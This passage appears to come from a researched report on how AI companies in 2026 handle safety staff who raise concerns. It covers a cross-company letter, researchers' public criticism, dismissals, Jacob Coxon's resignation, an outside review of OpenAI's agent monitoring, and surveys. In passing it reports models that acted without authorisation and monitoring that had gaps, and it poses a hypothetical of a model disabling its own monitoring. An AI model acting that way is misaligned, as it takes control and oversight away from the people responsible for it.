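Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks pressure of this kind works better than people expect. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* gives two reasons: many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and executives fear that staff who lose faith will leave and put off recruits. The second reason implies that well-known researchers have more influence than junior staff. The Google and OpenAI retreats both fit his argument. But both retreats concerned rules, which a company can change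 easily, and none of the dismissed people in the table is known to have returned to their job.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best evidence that managers tolerate dissent is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that staff from several AI companies published in July 2026. It argued that industry, government and society may need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. It warned that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that more than 1,300 employees signed.

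Some company leaders signed the letter themselves. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report, lists among the signatories Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. A junior researcher who signs the same letter as her chief executive or chief scientist has good reason to think she won't lose her job for signing.

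The executives also risked fairly little by signing. In the letter, they asked for the option to slow down, but didn't call any company reckless or set a date. Their signatures didn't formally commit their employers to anything. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training, partly because of such concerns and partly to investigate incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. But by 28 August, OpenAI had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than its latest release.

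Jasmine Wang, who promoted the letter at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading developers. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the letter or feared the consequences, and the figure doesn't show how many fall into each group. Wang was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October, though probably not for signing the letter.

### Staff who criticise their employer and stay

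In September 2026, two researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of a former colleague's attack on the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is "not clearly on track" to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

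There are no public reports that Anthropic disciplined either man, although it had an obvious motive to do so because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic's executives say much the same about the risk of extinction, so Hubinger's estimate did not contradict the company's position. His remark about the missing plan was bolder. Management would find it harder to back a current researcher who publicly accused named executives of skipping a test, and no such case at Anthropic is publicly known.

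OpenAI also lets staff complain in public, and thezvi credits it with letting them post freely for years. Before his dismissal, Tomek Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. While employed there, Mikita Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI dismissed both in October, for reasons it says were unrelated to these views.

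Korbak's post shows that a prominent critic felt free to speak shortly before he lost his job. If OpenAI's account is true, the post is good evidence that the company tolerated his opinions and objected only to how he handled information. If the critic's account is true, staff who relied on the same freedom were less safe than they thought.

### Opening records to outside investigators

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took the unusual step of letting METR and Redwood Research examine its agents' records and its monitoring system and publish unflattering findings. This helped any employee who had worried about the monitoring, because outsiders confirmed that it had gaps. The outside inquiry addressed the substance of those employees' concerns better than a memo from the managers who had built the system would have.

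Opening the records is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats individuals. The company did so after a breach that had already harmed another business, and months earlier executives had reportedly rejected two employees' warnings about monitoring. OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, and he later lost his job partly over how he had communicated with an outside researcher. A company can welcome investigators and still punish the employee who talks to them most, unless it has put in writing what that employee may say.

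### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI for most of three years and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He resigned on 8 September with a post on X that accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

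Coxon objected to the race between AI companies and didn't accuse his managers of hiding a danger. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure. He thought its safety efforts were sincere but inadequate. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he took his concerns to his bosses and thought about moving to a safety role, then decided even this would feel like "being complicit in the race". How his bosses responded is not public.

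Anthropic first responded publicly two days after the resignation. *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not address Coxon's argument that competition could wear down these same measures.

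Amodei came closer to answering Coxon in a later CNN interview. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, as quoted in Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He added that Coxon had considered Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. That is a generous reading, since Coxon's post began by saying that neither company was acting responsibly, but it fits his remarks about Anthropic's sincerity. Amodei also used the interview to promote his plan for slowing development, which includes placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

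On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties companies pay. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said. Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, appeared for the company by video. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send people only after the speaker's office warned that it could issue subpoenas. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment and does not appear to have answered Coxon's testimony separately.

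Anthropic behaved well towards Coxon by the standards of this industry. Its chief executive partly agreed with him on television, and no attempt to sue or silence him has come to light. But he had already resigned, so it is unclear whether he would have kept his role if he had published the same post without resigning. Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic safety researcher, resigned earlier in 2026. He described how hard it is to live by one's values at work and, according to Notebookcheck, believes that even organisations with strong principles face constant pressure to compromise. He made no public claim of retaliation either.

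### Surveys and interviews

No published survey shows what share of AI safety staff have suffered retaliation or feel that their managers support them. The available studies cover related questions or people in related jobs.

The largest survey is *People, Power and Technology*, published in 2019 by the British think tank Doteveryone. It asked 1,010 technology workers whether they had seen decisions about a technology that could have negative consequences for people or society. Overall, 28% had, compared with 59% of those who worked on AI. Nearly a fifth of the people who had seen such decisions left their company as a result. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered all kinds of technology firms, so the 59% figure is weak evidence about the large developers of 2026. The results do suggest that people who work on AI saw such decisions about twice as often as technology workers in general.

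Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people responsible for AI ethics in technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. These workers struggled to get attention when a launch was near, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Because companies left ethics to individual persuasion, people, especially those from marginalised groups, took a personal risk each time they raised an issue. This helps explain why an employee may fear for her job even at a company with a good written policy.

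In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns and what they did about them. Many felt unable to act because they feared for their jobs or their right to stay in the country, or because their company rewarded other things. Only some worked on AI, and the sample was not random, so the study shows how fear can keep staff from acting but not how often it does.

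Two surveys reached staff at the leading developers. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they worried about how their employers were developing AI. He gives no sample size or percentages, and employees can have that worry without fearing their managers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative asked more directly about reporting channels in its survey, but it doesn't give a sample size either.

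A useful survey would ask all staff at several developers every year whether they had raised a safety concern, whether anyone had answered it, and what happened to their job afterwards. An outside body would have to run the survey, because few people will tell their employer that they are afraid of it.

### Why the known cases may mislead

A concern that managers handle well rarely becomes news. Suppose a tester finds that a model can disable its own monitoring, her director delays the release for two weeks, and engineers fix the fault. She has no reason to call a journalist, and confidentiality may stop her from mentioning it. People outside the companies can't estimate how many such cases there are for every dismissal, so they can't tell from public disputes how likely an employee is to suffer for speaking up.

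Privacy and the risk of a defamation claim often keep employers from defending themselves fully, so their silence is weak evidence of guilt. thezvi, though sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that legal and ethical reasons may explain its silence about the October dismissals. But a company can always hire an independent reviewer and publish one sentence saying whether the evidence supported its decision. None of the companies in these disputes is known to have done so.

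Former employees have interests too. A dismissed researcher wants to protect her reputation, and may hope for a settlement or a job with a competitor. Aschenbrenner became well known after he left OpenAI and founded an investment fund that bets on AI's progress. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity but kept shares in its competitor OpenAI, although he criticised both companies. Such interests are a reason to look for documents and dates that support a person's account, but they don't make the account false.

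Most of the known dismissals of safety or ethics staff were at OpenAI, which accounts for six of the eight cases mentioned here. Google accounts for the other two. OpenAI may treat its critics worse than its competitors treat theirs, and the repeated disputes give that view some support. Its disputes may also be more likely to become public, because it attracts more press attention than any other developer. After it released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms in 2024, they could also speak more freely than people elsewhere. Nolan notes that Anthropic has largely avoided public rebukes from its researchers.

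The small number of cases at Meta and xAI is weak evidence about either company, because outsiders don't know what their departing staff sign. Staff may be silent because their contracts forbid criticism rather than because they approve. Before October 2026, an outsider might have concluded that Google DeepMind's London researchers had few complaints, when some of them had contracts that forbade criticism for life.
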